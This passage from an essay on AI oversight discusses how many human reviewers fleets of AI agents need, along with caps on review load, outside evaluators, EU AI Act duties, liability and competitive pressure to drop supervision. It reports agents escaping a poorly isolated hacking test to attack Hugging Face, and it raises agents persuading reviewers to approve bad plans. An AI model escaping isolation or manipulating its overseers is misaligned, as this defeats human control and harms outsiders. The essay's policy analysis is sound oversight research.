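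Davenport offers no measurement to support the number ten, though it is close to the seven agents in the earlier fan-out example. A ban on teams of more than ten wouldn't have prevented the attack by OpenAI's agents, because they were supposed to be working alone during the hacking test. A useful limit would have to cover connections between agents, such as a shared server, as well as the number that officially work together. A strict limit would also have ruled out the 10,000-agent run that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, though a much smaller group might have found the proof.

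Economic theory offers some support for treating team size as adjustable. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, models a designer who chooses both how many agents to use and how to reward them. When conditions change, such as when results become more uncertain, the best number of agents changes but the best rewards stay the same. This also holds when the designer pays a supervisory agent to measure the others' performance. However, the model treats all worker agents as identical and defines the best team size as the one that earns the designer the most. It leaves out harm to outsiders, so the most profitable team could be larger than a safe one.

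A cap on review work would be more precise than a cap on agents, because an agent that formats documents may produce one case for review a year, while one that makes payments may produce several a day. Naito proposes such a cap for patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Each submission would receive a score based on features a computer can count, such as pages or claims, and the institution would limit the total score it accepts for ordinary review.

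A company could do something similar by giving each project a weekly budget of review hours and starting new agents only when the budget has room. This should be easier for a company than for a patent office, which can't control how many applications people send. In Naito's simulations, the cap postponed overload by a median of three years compared with improving review alone, but most runs lost this advantage if the effect on the workload faded within about six years. These results depend on assumed values, and he calls the underlying constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis.

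### Outside evaluators and a slower pace

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies should slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He first proposes giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

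Evaluators can check whether the company's values for the staffing formula are correct, though they don't reduce any of the quantities in it. Anthropic's reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator with full access could find out whether 50 cases a week is a ceiling and could plant attacks to measure how many reach a person. If the filters were discarding half of the serious cases, the estimate of 56 reviewers for a million agents would have to rise to at least 112.

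Amodei also proposes that companies in democratic countries coordinate on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Slower growth helps more than a single round of hiring. If the review workload doubled each year instead of growing fivefold, doubling the staff would keep up with it for a year instead of five months. But Amodei wants to slow the growth of models' capabilities, which would give researchers time to build better monitors without necessarily reducing the number of cases. A company could still run more copies of the models it already has.

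In November, Amodei followed this with proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Amodei presents its five elements as a minimum for an effective law. Thezvi also objects to the essay's premise that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. If thezvi is right, a company could hire enough reviewers, pass every outside check and still run systems that nobody can supervise.

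### Legal duties

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be overseen by people who can monitor them and detect and address anomalies. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has delayed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some types of system and 2 August 2028 for others.

Many agents will remain outside Article 14 even then. A system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if it is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as the administration of justice or access to education. An agent that selects university applicants could easily qualify, but a million agents writing software or proving theorems might not. Companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to identify and reduce large-scale risks.

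Article 14 requires competent reviewers but sets no maximum number of agents per reviewer. Naito objects that rules like this presume reviewers can still scrutinise what they approve. A company with overloaded reviewers might therefore comply only on paper. Regulators could reduce this risk by asking for the results of planted-error tests instead of a description of the review process.

Liability instead changes how much a company gains by hiring reviewers. In the earlier table, moving from the 90% monitor to the 99% monitor takes about 225 more reviewers and catches 90 more harmful actions a month. If a reviewer costs $10,000 a month, each additional catch costs about $25,000. A company that considers only its own finances will pay for the better monitor if it expects a missed action to cost it more than that.

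Courts may soon clarify how much companies have to pay. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged attacks, including the one on Hugging Face, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Blycha and colleagues also argue that published incidents have made this kind of harm foreseeable, so a company can't use its agents' unpredictability as an excuse. People still disagree about whether companies should be liable even when they have taken reasonable care.

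### Whether people can stay in charge

All these proposals assume that organisations will keep paying for supervision. In a 2024 paper, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues warned that they may not. As AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, organisations that keep expensive human checks could lose out to those that drop them. Companies, governments and armed forces might then hand control to AI without deciding to.

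Lee replies in Understanding AI that people can let agents do routine work and keep the strategic decisions for themselves. He points out that banks, hospitals and aircraft makers could already work faster with less oversight, but a serious mistake would harm them more than the extra speed would help. They usually have someone write a proposal, ask others to review it, and then carry it out. He expects this to continue because the last step is often limited by how fast physical work can be done. If a factory takes a year to build, a week spent reviewing the design adds only about 2% to the total time.

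In software, by contrast, if an agent writes a program in ten minutes and then waits four hours for a reviewer, review accounts for 96% of the time. A competitor that skips review can work 25 times as fast. Lee's argument is therefore weakest for AI companies, whose research consists largely of software and where human review is already a constraint. Amodei's call for companies to coordinate also makes most sense if a company that slowed down alone would fall behind, which is close to Bengio and Hinton's point.

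Lee's arrangement would not need many people. Suppose that each week one agent in 1,000 brings a strategic decision to a person, who spends five hours on it. If each reviewer spends 30 hours a week on these decisions, a million agents would need about 167 reviewers, and 50 million would need about 8,300. A large company could afford this, so cost alone wouldn't require removing people from these decisions.

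It is harder to know which decisions are strategic. A person may choose between two drugs using reports from agents that have already decided which measurements to discard. Lee rightly argues that even a brilliant agent lacks some of the context and values that people bring to a decision. A chief executive may not realise that she forgot to mention an important requirement until she sees the plans for a factory. But she can also know exactly what she wants and still fail to notice a flaw in the design.

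A reader of Lee's article also objected that isolation works only if the agent can't break out, and human approval works only if the agent can't talk people into approving a bad plan. Lee answers in part that he doesn't expect superintelligence. But the attack on Hugging Face, which happened after he wrote, shows that agents don't need to be superintelligent to escape. OpenAI had isolated those agents badly, but if a leading AI company made this mistake, less experienced organisations probably will too.

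Lee's examples also come mostly from industries where mistakes are expensive for the organisation that makes them. A bank that approves bad loans loses its own money, and an aircraft maker whose planes crash loses customers. In July, OpenAI's agents did much of their damage to another company. When the losses fall on outsiders, a developer has much less reason to pay for review unless a regulator or a court makes it pay for them.
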